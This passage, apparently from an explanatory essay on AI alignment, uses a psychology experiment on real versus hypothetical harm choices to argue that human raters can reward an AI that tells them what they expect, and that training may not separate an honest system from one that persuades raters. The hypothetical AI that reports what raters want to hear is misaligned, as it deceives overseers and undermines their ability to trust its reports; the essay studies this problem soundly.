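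The experiment with money shows how easily raters could be wrong. Before running it, FeldmanHall and colleagues described it to 88 people and asked whether participants would do more or less harm when the choice was real. Of these, 74% expected participants to be kinder and keep less money, but participants actually kept more. If these people had been rating an AI's forecasts, most would have given high ratings to one that got the direction wrong.

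For actual choices, developers can fix this by running the experiment and training the AI on what people did. A system that reports its best estimate would then do better than one that tries to convince the raters. Developers could make the difference as clear as possible by including many cases where raters expect the wrong answer.

They can't do this for Ruth's idealised choice, because her year of reflection will never produce a result to train on. They could train the AI to report its estimates honestly on questions with known answers and hope it continues to do so, but both systems might behave identically throughout that training if the raters' mistakes never come up. A more capable AI would be better at estimating both what Ruth would conclude and what the raters want to hear, but its capability doesn't determine which of the two it reports.
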